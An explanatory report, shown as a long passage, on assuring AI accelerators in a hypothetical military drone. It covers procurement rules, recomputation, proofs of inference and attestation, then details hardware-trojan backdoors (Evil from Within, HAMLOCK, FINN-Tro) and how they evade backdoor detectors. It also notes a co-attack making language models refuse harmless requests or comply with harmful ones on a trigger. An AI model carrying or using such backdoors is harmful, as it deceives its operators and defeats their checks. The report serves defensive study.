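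Commercial economics soon undermined this arrangement. IBM gave up chipmaking and, as Coleman notes, paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. GlobalFoundries' main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the 2015 sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and the programme could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips. In 2023, Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit any process finer than 12 nanometres.

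The panel also found that the vast majority of DoD's chip purchases did not go through the trusted supply chain. Most were ordinary commercial products. Even for the chips it covered, the Trusted Foundry mainly protected classified designs from disclosure and did not by itself offer further assurance. The panel considered it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff had not subverted production.

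The Department of Defense has been developing an alternative called quantifiable assurance, which relies on data about the chip instead of trust in the people who make it. In workshop slides cleared for release in 2020, the department described the goal as a "zero-trust" architecture covering a chip's whole life. Factories already measure their production closely to catch defects, and analysts can search the same data for signs of tampering. An unexpected delay, for example, might mean that somebody had a chance to interfere with a batch.

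Coleman's panel thought quantifiable assurance was promising but misleadingly named, because assurance "cannot be measured or quantified". The method depends on foundries agreeing to share data, and DoD's version did not yet cover off-the-shelf chips, which DoD buys in the largest numbers. The panel wanted both quantifiable assurance and the Trusted Foundry, but MeriTalk reported that it advised spending more on the first and less on the second. The panel reasoned that design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration are the riskiest stages, while making masks and wafers, where past efforts had concentrated, is the least vulnerable.

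Current DoD policy uses both trusted suppliers and evidence-based assurance. Since February 2024, DoD programmes have needed senior approval to buy chips from suppliers outside the trusted list, according to Blessing. A 2025 instruction, DoDI 5200.50, requires evidence-based assurance and is meant particularly for cases where no trusted supplier is available.

### Section 224 and Section 5949

Congress also required DoD, in section 224 of the 2020 defence authorisation act (reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*), to set security standards by 1 January 2021 for the chips and related services it buys. The standards must cover factory location, company ownership, the workforce and access during production. Since 1 January 2023, DoD has had to buy only products that meet them, unless no such product exists or the price is prohibitive. Either exemption could easily apply to an advanced accelerator.

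The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that the department had fallen behind the statutory deadline for the standards, and slides the department presented that July still showed them as drafts or plans. In August 2023, seven months after the purchasing duty began, Coleman's panel reported "significant gaps" in standards for chip assurance. Section 224 remains law, but Blessing wrote in November 2025 that DoD's policies on trusted chips still had gaps between intent and implementation.

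Section 5949 of the 2023 act bans particular sources instead of setting a standard for all of them. It names three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and lets the secretaries of defense and commerce add companies connected to the governments of certain foreign countries. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, set out the details in a proposed rule on 17 February 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The council does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

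Under the proposal, agencies could not buy electronics containing the banned chips. For critical systems, they could not buy electronics that use other products containing them either. The FAR Council's example is a ground control station for a drone that has a banned chip inside. The main exemptions are:

- Equipment that agencies acquired before the ban starts, together with its spare parts and support.
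- Commercial products and services with no alternative source, until 23 December 2028.
- Chips that the government adds to the list after it has awarded a contract, unless a later modification brings them in.
- Most commercial services other than IT and telecommunications.

Agency heads could also grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm critical national security interests.

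Suppliers would have to certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that their products comply. The inquiry can consist of searching manufacturers' websites, using supply-chain research tools and asking suppliers. A company that later discovers or suspects a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. The FAR Council estimates the total cost to the public and the government at about $1.9 billion over ten years. It justifies checking early by pointing out that a chip's risks become much harder to identify and mitigate once it is part of a finished product. That is a good argument for establishing provenance, but the certificate only covers who made the chip.

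China has adopted similar rules against foreign chips. In March 2024 the Financial Times described Chinese procurement guidelines that steer government agencies towards "safe and reliable" processors. A state testing body had published a list of approved processors, all from Chinese companies. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The American list of banned sources and the Chinese list of approved processors both treat a chip's nationality as evidence of its safety. An auditor in a third country, who may distrust both governments, learns little about a particular chip from either list.

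### Where provenance falls short

A ministry may learn from careful records which foundry made its accelerator and still have no practical way to choose another. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all of the world's most advanced processors, and a company can't move a finished design from one of them to another without substantial rework. The National Academies note that neither DoD nor its contractors can maintain their own advanced factories for the small and varied batches that the military needs.

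A factory's location is also weak evidence of what it produced. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024) warns that American fabrication alone will not keep defects, malware or spyware out of chips. A domestic foundry can manufacture a design that contains a compromised block from abroad, and a domestic employee can take a bribe to tamper with a chip.

Older equipment poses a different problem because military systems often outlast the production of their chips. Maintenance crews then buy leftover stock from resellers, who may have no record of where it has been. Some of it is counterfeit, such as used chips with new markings. Blessing lists American measures against counterfeits since 2013, including a 2019 rule requiring contractors to report suspect parts to a shared database. Section 5949 does little to address this problem because it exempts replacement parts for existing equipment.

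Supporters can reply that provenance is meant to narrow down who could have tampered with a chip, not to prove that no one did. If the drone's accelerator came from an unknown reseller, almost anyone could have altered it. If a complete record shows who handled it, an attacker has to be one of those people, recruit one of them, or break into one of the companies on the record. If something goes wrong, investigators know whom to question and which other drones contain parts from the same batch.

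A record of the hardware's origin also makes a named company answerable for what it supplied. To encourage reporting, the proposed rule on Section 5949 would protect companies from civil liability when they promptly disclose a banned chip in a product that someone else made. But the threat of a lawsuit won't deter a supplier whose own government has ordered it to cooperate. Accountability also begins only when somebody discovers the tampering, which may be after the attack if the tampering stays dormant until triggered. Accountability is therefore a convincing reason to keep records, but it doesn't remove the need for testing.

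### Checking the drone's parts

The camera is probably the hardest part to trace, because several of its components may come from other firms. A seller's general assurance is weak evidence, as the Royal Navy's boats showed. The team should ask for a hardware bill of materials and confirm the important entries with the companies it lists. If the camera has no secret key, the team can open a few units from each delivery and compare their circuit boards with those of the tested drones. This would reveal a replaced component, but not one that had been altered internally. Even a complete parts list would not show whether the camera contacts an outside address, but the team can check that more directly by monitoring its network traffic.

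The contractor should buy the accelerator from the chip company or an authorised distributor, and the team should run the identity check on all 500 drones. The check is automatic, so there is little reason to test only a sample. It would catch the 25 substitutes from the example at the start, unless the counterfeiter had obtained genuine keys. The contract should also require the chip company to name the foundry and packaging firm, and to give notice before changing either. These steps would establish that the drones contain the chips the company meant to sell, but would not reveal what is in the licensed blocks inside those chips.

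The firmware offers the best opportunity to establish origin because the team can reproduce it. If the board vendor provides the source code and build instructions, the team can compile the firmware and compare its hash with the hash of the firmware on the drone. For later updates, the ministry can require its own signature in addition to the vendor's, so that a dishonest engineer at the vendor can't install an update alone. The team should still obtain its compiler independently of the vendor, because if both use the same compromised compiler, the hashes will match even though the firmware contains a backdoor.

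## The case for leaving the hardware opaque and checking its results

An auditor can compare the outputs of two unrelated accelerators, even though comparing their layouts isn't useful. If the drone's accelerator labels a truck "civilian" and an unrelated computer, given the same weights and image, labels it "military vehicle", the auditor has found a fault without needing to know who made the accelerator or what is inside it.

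Supporters of this position point out that checking an answer can take much less trust, and often much less work, than producing it. Suppose a calculator of unknown origin factors 8,051 into 83 and 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but anyone can check them with one multiplication on paper, which would expose a wrong pair regardless of any hidden circuits in the calculator.

Checking results also deals with dormant triggers more directly than testing or provenance does. A test team has to guess what an enemy will paint on a roof. A check during or after a mission uses the image the drone saw, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is. In the earlier notation, the auditor checks whether F(x; h) equals F(x) for that image x. The check can't establish that F(x) is correct, so it won't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

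### Recomputing a sample

The simplest check is recomputation. The drone saves some of its frames together with their labels, and after landing the team runs those frames through the approved model on a different computer. If the team rechecks a random share s of all outputs, and the chip altered m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s at 5%, the team has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered outputs, but a 5% chance if only one output was altered.

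A trigger painted on a truck usually affects many outputs. At 30 frames a second, a truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, and a 5% sample is almost certain to include at least one of them. But if the attacker needs only one false output, such as the label on a single still photograph, the team must recheck 95% of all outputs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The auditor can also check a fixed number of records instead of a fixed share. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random samples will include at least one false record with probability 96%, regardless of the total. An auditor can therefore check a large workload with little computation, but this works only against an adversary who falsifies a steady percentage. Suppose all 500 drones fly for an hour and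 produce 54 million frames, and a trigger alters the 300 frames that show one truck. A sample of 3,200 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. The team should therefore sample a share of each drone's frames. Rechecking 5% of the 54 million frames takes 45 minutes on a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

Cankaya has in mind a "covert adversary", who cheats only when detection is unlikely. A country that has signed an arms-control treaty might fit. But a wartime enemy who wants to get one convoy past the drone may not care whether the team discovers the trick the next day.

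The sampling also has to be secret. If the accelerator can detect which frames the drone will save, it can behave correctly on only those, so a separate component should choose them at random after the label is final. The team should compare its own results with the labels that reached the ground station, because a compromised computer could send one label and log another. The drone must save the exact numbers that entered the classifier, because Cidon and colleagues found that compression alone can change a label. For colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, an hour of uncompressed frames takes up about 133 gigabytes, and a 5% sample takes up about 6.6 gigabytes.

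### What makes two computers unrelated

Recomputation fails if both computers make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each of two chips has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the chances are independent. The probability that both contain one is 0.01%. But if both include the same licensed circuit block, which has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the probability of a joint failure is at least 0.5%, so adding the second chip at best halves the risk.

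Different brand names are weak evidence of independence. Two competing chip companies may use the same foundry, design software and licensed circuit blocks, and their products may run the same machine-learning library. Two suppliers with no parts in common may be subject to the same government, which could order both to make their hardware recognise the same trigger.

The computer that checks the results can be slow. The drone needs a modern accelerator to keep up with its camera, but the checks can run overnight at the base. The ministry can therefore use an older processor from a factory it controls or trusts, even if that factory can't make advanced chips. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) applies a similar idea to cryptographic devices, by building high-assurance hardware from untrusted components.

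Untampered chips also round differently from one another, so the auditor normally has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker may try to hide within that tolerance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) sets the tolerance for language models using runs on trusted hardware. Cankaya avoids the need for a tolerance by imitating every rounding step of several Nvidia chips in software on an ordinary processor. In tests on a small language model, the imitation matched the real chips bit for bit. The method needs a record of the chip type, software versions and number of inputs processed together, so an undisclosed dependency that affects rounding would show up as a mismatch. So far it covers only Nvidia hardware.

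When two computers give different results, the auditor still has to find out which one is wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle such a dispute without repeating the whole calculation. The two computers compare their intermediate results halfway through, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on until they reach the first step on which they differ. A referee then performs only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The method assumes that at least one computer is honest, because two that collude can report the same wrong result without triggering a dispute.

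### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices with a small fraction of the arithmetic needed to compute it.

Suppose an untrusted chip receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. The checker picks a random list of n zeros and ones, called r. It multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C multiplied by r:

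A(Br) = Cr ?

If C really is AB, the two sides always match. If they differ, the chip's answer is wrong.

In a small example, the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns C, which has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the checker catches the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses the error because the zero cancels the column that contains it.

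Each round of the check misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If the product is wrong, the error matrix D = C − AB has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With every number in r except the j-th held fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr, so at least one of the two choices makes that entry nonzero and exposes the error. If each round uses a fresh r, the probability that 20 rounds all miss the error is at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

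The check takes less computation because it never multiplies two full matrices. For n by n matrices, each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers, so 20 rounds take about 60n². The ordinary method for computing AB takes n³. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the check takes about one sixty-eighth as many multiplications as the ordinary method.

The guarantee holds whatever the chip does, as long as r is unpredictable to it. A chip that had r in advance could produce errors that cancel. The arithmetic must also be exact, because ordinary rounding would make the two sides differ. This suits the drone's quantized model reasonably well, since a chip can multiply and add 8-bit integers without rounding.

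### From one product to a whole classifier

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) used Freivalds' test to check entire image classifiers. They split each calculation between a fast, untrusted graphics chip and a slow, trusted processor. In their experiments, the trusted part ran in Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine's software.

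The fast chip multiplies each layer's inputs by the layer's weights and returns the product. The trusted processor checks the product, applies the layer's simple nonlinear function, and sends the result back as the input to the next layer. An error in one layer therefore can't reach the next without passing a check. In VGG16, a classic image classifier, the nonlinear functions account for only about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread.

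To make the arithmetic exact, Tramèr and Boneh rounded the weights and inputs to integers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also drew the test's random values from about a million possibilities instead of just 0 and 1, so each round misses a wrong product about once in a million times instead of half the time. With two rounds per layer, the chance that any false result from the fast chip would pass the checks in a 50-layer network was less than 1 in 22 billion.

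A classifier uses the same weights for every image, so the trusted processor can do part of the checking in advance. It generates a secret list of numbers s, computes Ws once for the layer's weight matrix W, and stores the result. When the fast chip returns output y for input x, the processor compares y · s with x · (Ws). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one round of this check takes 8,192 multiplications, while recomputing the layer would take 16.8 million. The processor can reuse s for many images as long as s stays hidden from the fast chip.

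With this shortcut, Slalom classified images with VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as the trusted processor alone. With MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, it was 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast, because MobileNet's layers do so little arithmetic that checking their results instead of recomputing them saves less. An unchecked graphics chip was at least 50 times as fast as the trusted processor, so checking cut its speed by more than half. The checks also required the two chips to exchange more than 50 megabytes for each VGG16 image.

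### Proofs of inference

In Slalom, the checker needs a fast connection to the chip and takes part in every layer. A proof of inference removes both requirements. The computer that runs the model also produces a file showing that a committed set of weights turns a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the file later on their own machine. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the file reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the output implies, so a contractor could prove which model it ran without handing over the model.

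These proofs break the calculation into equations and check them all at a few random points, much as Freivalds' test checks a whole matrix with one random list. A chip can withhold a proof, but it can't produce a convincing proof of a false result except by breaking the underlying cryptography or by an extremely unlikely chance.

The obstacle has been the computation needed to produce a proof, which Anchuri and colleagues say is typically at least 1,000 times that of the calculation itself. *ZKTorch* (2025) extended proofs to every model in a standard benchmark for edge devices, including the image classifier ResNet-50, but it used a server with four terabytes of memory. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) divided the proof into parts that a server could produce at the same time, which cut the proving time for one VGG16 image from 67.0 to 20.6 seconds. Checking the proof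 took under three milliseconds.

Language model outputs can now be proved too. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a model with 32.5 billion parameters on one graphics chip. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with his own software, and about 90 times as long as running it with faster standard software. The Sable proof isn't zero-knowledge, but Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that handles a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

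| System | Model | Hardware | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Server with 64 threads | About 2,646 seconds per token, according to Karvonen and colleagues |
| zkComposer (2026) | VGG16, an image classifier | Server with 192 cores | 20.6 seconds per image |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One Nvidia H100 | 223 seconds for 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens each, according to Solberg |
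| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The systems prove somewhat different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after its input, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Sable also proves an integer version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. An auditor who accepts such a proof still has to measure that version's accuracy.

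Methods that need less computation check only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a sample of a model's layers ran correctly, and its largest test was a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model. If a chip tampers with one layer and the auditor samples a tenth of them, the auditor misses the tampering nine times out of ten. Anchuri and colleagues instead follow a random path of neurons back from the output to the input and recompute each neuron on it, which takes milliseconds. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B and the image classifier ResNet-18, this reliably exposed a provider who had substituted a very different model. A hardware trojan that alters a few numbers in one layer is harder to catch, because a random path may miss them.

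The drone's audit team probably doesn't need a proof. It has the approved weights, so it can learn the same thing by running the model again, with a small fraction of the computation. Proofs are more useful when the contractor refuses to share its weights, or when the ministry has to convince an ally that doesn't trust the ministry's computers or its claims.

### Attestation

Recomputation and proofs check individual answers. Attestation instead gives the team evidence about the machine before it produces any. It extends the identity check from the previous section by adding a record of the code that the chip has loaded. A typical system works like this:

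1. During manufacture, the chip company puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At power-up, permanent code in the chip computes a hash of the firmware before running it.
3. The firmware does the same for the next piece of software, and so on. The last stage can include the compiled model. The chip stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
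4. The auditor sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes.
5. The auditor checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with an approved list.

The random number prevents a machine from passing the check by replaying an old report. If everything matches, the team knows that a chip with a registered key loaded the approved firmware and model. The team can check all 500 drones this way before take-off without running any images through the classifier.

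However, a hash covers only files, and the chip's circuits aren't files. If the accelerator contained a hidden circuit that changed "military vehicle" to "civilian" after the model had run, the report would be identical and still accurate about the software. The circuits that compute the hashes and sign the report are also part of the suspect chip, so a dishonest designer could make them report approved hashes while the chip runs something else.

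The auditor therefore has to trust the chip maker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how rival states could monitor each other's AI, describes what goes wrong when the designer is untrustworthy. The designer normally signs firmware updates, so it could approve malicious ones, and the other parties need a way to revoke its key. Keys must also be generated securely, because a designer that keeps copies of the secret keys can sign a false report for any machine. The approved hashes may also come from the designer. One suggested remedy is for the two sides to produce reference hashes together by simulating a proper start-up. The auditor would still have to confirm that the design contains no backdoors and that the manufactured chip matches it.

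### What the 2025 attacks showed

Attestation also depends on keeping the key secret from whoever holds the machine. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks published in 2025, targeted the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors using a device placed between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on the current type and also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

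Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. A valid signature is therefore weaker evidence if an adversary may have had physical access to the hardware.

Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. That position may be reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but it is much less reassuring for a drone, which can crash in enemy territory or spend a week at an outside repair depot. The published attacks were on servers, and a drone's computer may be easier or harder to open. The ministry should still assume that an enemy who captures a drone can eventually extract its key. It should give each drone its own key and stop accepting that key when the drone goes missing.

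### Checking the drone's results in flight

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each one, but zkComposer needs 20.6 seconds on a large server to prove one VGG16 result. The drone would take 618 more frames in that time, so proofs are far too slow for use in flight. Recomputing the sample after landing is practical, and analysts who study the footage the next morning can wait for the check. But a commander who acts on a label within a minute could use the check only to explain a mistake afterwards.

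A second computer on board would be fast enough, but it would use power and add weight. If it were as efficient as the accelerator, rechecking every frame would roughly double the energy spent on classification. An older chip from a trusted factory would probably use more energy per image. If it used ten times as much, rechecking 5% of frames would increase the energy spent on classification by 50%. Rechecking only alerts would save energy but miss false "civilian" labels.

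Slalom's method requires less computation on the second chip, because that chip verifies the arithmetic without repeating it. But the two chips would exchange 1.5 gigabytes a second, assuming 50 megabytes per image and 30 images a second. That is feasible on a circuit board but not over an ordinary drone's radio link. The accelerator also has to return the exact sums from each layer. If it rounds them internally and returns only the final scores, the second chip can't verify the arithmetic.

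The contractor could instead send frames to a checker on the ground, but the drone may lose contact. It would then have to either stop reporting labels, which would let an enemy with a jammer silence it, or report them unchecked, which would let the enemy switch off the check just before using the trigger. The ministry should decide in advance which failure it prefers. For a surveillance drone, the better choice is probably to keep recording, mark the labels as unchecked, and recompute them when the drone returns.

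All of these arrangements need a checker that the team can trust. It has to receive the image by a route that bypasses the accelerator, keep its random choices secret, and control which label leaves the drone. It also has to be a separate chip. The Jetson Orin in Russia's V2U, for example, combines a graphics processor and a general-purpose processor on one chip, so using one to check the other would leave the same company responsible for both. Checking the results can reduce the need for provenance to one small, slow chip, which the ministry has a better chance of buying from a trusted factory or inspecting.

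Even a perfect checker can only check the accelerator's result against the image it receives. If the camera has already removed a truck from that image, the checker will confirm the accelerator's result that the road is empty.

Correct labels also don't rule out other behavior, such as leaking the drone's position or shutting down on command. The contractor can make a leak harder by connecting the accelerator only to the checker, with no route of its own to the radio. The checker would easily detect a shutdown, but the drone would need a spare accelerator to continue its mission.

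## Whether a chip can change a classification while the model stays clean

Several research teams have shown that an altered chip can make a classifier label nearly every image correctly and give the attacker's label to the rest. Ordinary tests can miss this, which gives the ministry a reason to pay for provenance records or recomputation. This kind of attack dates from 2018, when Clements and Lao showed that circuits attached to about 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a digit classifier could force a chosen label on a chosen image without affecting the test results.

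### A chip that replaces thirty weights

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues altered a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran a traffic-sign classifier on it. The classifier recognized ordinary signs about as well as before, but it usually labeled a stop sign carrying a particular pattern as "right of way".

The attack requires access at two times. Before manufacture, someone has to add a circuit to the accelerator. The circuit could come from one of the chip company's designers, a supplier of a licensed circuit block, the foundry, or someone who intercepts the design files. One dishonest party is often enough. The customer's model usually doesn't exist yet, so the circuit contains no backdoor and does nothing at first. Later, someone has to reach a device in service, copy its model and load a few replacement weights into the circuit. For a car, Warnecke and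 colleagues suggest this could happen through a routine inspection, a break-in or a remote connection. The attackers don't need the training data, and the people who alter the chip can work separately from those who load the weights.

The obvious opportunity to tamper with a drone is a visit to an outside repair depot. An attacker could put the circuit in all 500 drones and load replacement weights into only a few, months after the acceptance tests. The ten drones the team tested would have labelled every image using the original weights, whatever was painted on the trucks.

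The team would also find nothing wrong with the model file. Suppose the accelerator requests a weight and the drone's memory delivers the correct value, 49, but the added circuit writes 112 into the small internal buffer that supplies the multipliers. The file's hash still matches because its bytes haven't changed. A copy of the drone's working memory would match too, because 112 exists only inside the accelerator. Attestation that signs hashes of what the drone loaded wouldn't detect the change either. A backdoor detector that examines the file would correctly report that it is clean.

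Warnecke and colleagues measured the attack on a real board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. With 30 weights replaced, the model mislabeled 78.15% of the stop signs with the pattern. Replacing more weights raised this to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 94%, compared with 94.49% for the unmodified quantized model, so a tester who expected some loss from quantization would have seen nothing unusual. The circuit grew by 0.24% and took no extra time to run. The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems to count only the final layer, since the whole network has millions of parameters.

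The experiment avoided some difficulties that a real attacker would face. The team loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, which is impossible on a chip with fixed circuits. Such a chip would need a hidden channel to receive the weights, and the researchers did not build one. They argue that the attack would carry over easily because accelerators such as Google's have a similar architecture. They also used stored test images, in which the pattern covered 6.25% of the picture, the area of a square a quarter of the picture's width. A pattern painted on a truck's roof would also have to remain recognizable in shade, at a distance and through the drone's camera.

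### A backdoor divided between the model and the chip

HAMLOCK splits a backdoor between the model and the accelerator so that neither part causes harm alone. The attacker alters up to three neurons in the model so that they respond unusually to the trigger, but the model still gives the right label. A small circuit in the accelerator detects this response and raises the score of the attacker's label. Amgain and colleagues presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 and have published their code.

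One company could do all of this if customers hired it to fit their models to custom chips. A customer might send it a clean model, which the company would alter before delivery. A hash can help in this case because the customer has the original file. If the audit team repeats the quantization and compares the result with the version on the device, the altered neurons will show up. But if the customer downloaded a model that the attacker had already altered and posted in a public repository, the approved file contains the alteration and its hash will match.

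Amgain and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits, German traffic signs, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. On trusted hardware, the altered models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered images. On altered hardware, they gave it to 100% of triggered images when the attack used one neuron, and to between 93% and 100% when it used three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, which an auditor who had never seen the clean model would have no reason to find suspicious.

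The researchers then tested several backdoor detectors on HAMLOCK and on DFBA, an existing attack that hides the whole backdoor in the weights. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for tampered models, found neither attack in any of five trials. The other detectors try to pick out triggered images. In their scores below, 1 means perfect separation of triggered from clean images and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the different datasets, networks and versions of the attack.

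| Detector | What it examined | Score on HAMLOCK | Score on DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | Model alone, with access to the weights | 0.47–0.50 | 0.98–1.00 |
| TED | Model alone, with access to the weights | 0.47–0.51 | 0.89–0.99 |
| STRIP | Model alone, queries only | 0.47–0.60 | 0.48–0.63 |
| STRIP | Model on the altered hardware, queries only | 0.45–0.52 | Not applicable |
| BBCal | Model alone, queries only | 0.49–0.58 | 0.40–0.50 |
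| BBCal | Model on the altered hardware, queries only | 0.37–0.60 | Not applicable |

The results for IBD-PSC and TED are the best evidence that dividing the backdoor hides it. Both methods detected DFBA but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. They look for signs that an image is pushing the model towards a wrong label, but the HAMLOCK model doesn't give wrong labels on its own.

In tests of the complete system, STRIP and BBCal failed on HAMLOCK, but they did little or no better on DFBA, which has no hardware component. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence that these two detectors are weak, at least on these triggers, than that testing complete devices doesn't work. Some of their detection rates can also be misleading on their own. On one ImageNet network, BBCal flagged 79% of the triggered images but also 77% of the clean ones.

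Attempts to remove the backdoor failed too. After further training or pruning of the model, the one-neuron version still succeeded every time on altered hardware, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. This held even when the defenders trained on real examples of triggered images. The model already labels those images correctly, so training on them does not push the altered neurons to change. The paper says that HAMLOCK evades defences without being adapted to them, but the researchers adjusted the one-neuron version before the pruning test so that pruning would not trivially remove it.

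### How much the demonstrations prove

Nobody has manufactured a HAMLOCK chip, so the success rates on "altered hardware" presumably come from simulation. The researchers used commercial design software to estimate the size and power use of the added circuits, a step called synthesis. The circuits would add at most 0.10% to the accelerator's area and 3.4% to its power consumption.

The researchers ran no hardware tests. They argued that functional tests would almost never produce the internal state that activates the circuit, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra power it uses. The argument about power is plausible for most of their designs, where the increase was 0.05% or less, but less convincing for the one accelerator where it reached 3.4%.

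HAMLOCK covers only custom accelerators, not general-purpose GPUs and processors, so it would not directly apply to the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U, for example. If an accelerator runs many different models, the attacker also has to control the software that assigns each neuron to a part of the chip. A contractor can make the attack harder by buying standard chips and never sending its model to the chip company. But this doesn't remove the risk if the contractor uses the chip company's compiler, and it doesn't stop the attack in *Evil from Within*, which takes the model from a device in service.

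No independent team seems to have repeated either experiment exactly, but others have shown on real boards that altered hardware can defeat an unaltered model. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) modified FINN, an open-source tool that turns a quantized network into an FPGA circuit, so that it added a hidden circuit to the last layer of a classifier. The attacker has to corrupt the tool but doesn't need the user's trained model or training data. In the most damaging version, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs, which is about what guessing among ten labels would achieve.

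FINN's built-in check, which compares the circuit's output with the model's, missed the change because it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time. The hidden circuit counts images, and in the experiments it acted on every fifth image, or on every image from the fifth onwards. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught this, but a circuit set to act later could pass. At 30 frames a second, the drone classifies 108,000 frames in an hour, so a bench test of 3,000 images covers only the first 100 seconds of a flight. The team should run some drones without a restart for at least as long as their longest mission, and check the labels at the end.

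In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six circuits that alter weights so that accuracy declines gradually. On an FPGA running a small classifier, the circuits reduced accuracy to as low as 15.2% and added at most about 0.30% more logic. A unit with such a circuit might pass its acceptance test and then appear to wear out. Repeating the accuracy test during the drone's service life would reveal the decline, but it wouldn't show that somebody had caused it.

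These two attacks are cruder than HAMLOCK. The circuit in *FINN-Tro* can blind a drone, but it can't target one convoy, because it responds to a count and not to anything in the image. Ahmed and colleagues list input-dependent triggers as future work. An attacker who wants the classifier to miss particular trucks still needs to know something about the model.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extends the divided backdoor to larger language models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, altered so that a trigger would make them refuse harmless requests. The models refused 3.3% and 9.4% of the triggered requests without the altered hardware, and more than 99% with it. The researchers put their circuit into an FPGA design for a model with only 260,000 parameters, so the results for the larger models presumably come from simulation.

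They also ran a more informative test of a complete system than the one in HAMLOCK, using a version of the attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests. BEAT, a detector that sees only the system's answers, caught 93–97% of triggered requests when the harmful behaviour started with the first word, but only 5–12% when it started later in the answer. A classifier gives one label per image, so an attacker cannot use this delay against it. System-level detection can therefore work when the tester knows how an uncompromised system would answer, but an attacker who knows the detector's method may be able to evade detection.

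### Defences that cover both the model and the chip

The obvious defence is to recompute the classifier's outputs and compare the results. Warnecke and colleagues say that doing this for many outputs would reveal the discrepancies, but not the trigger behind them. Neither they nor Amgain and colleagues tried it.

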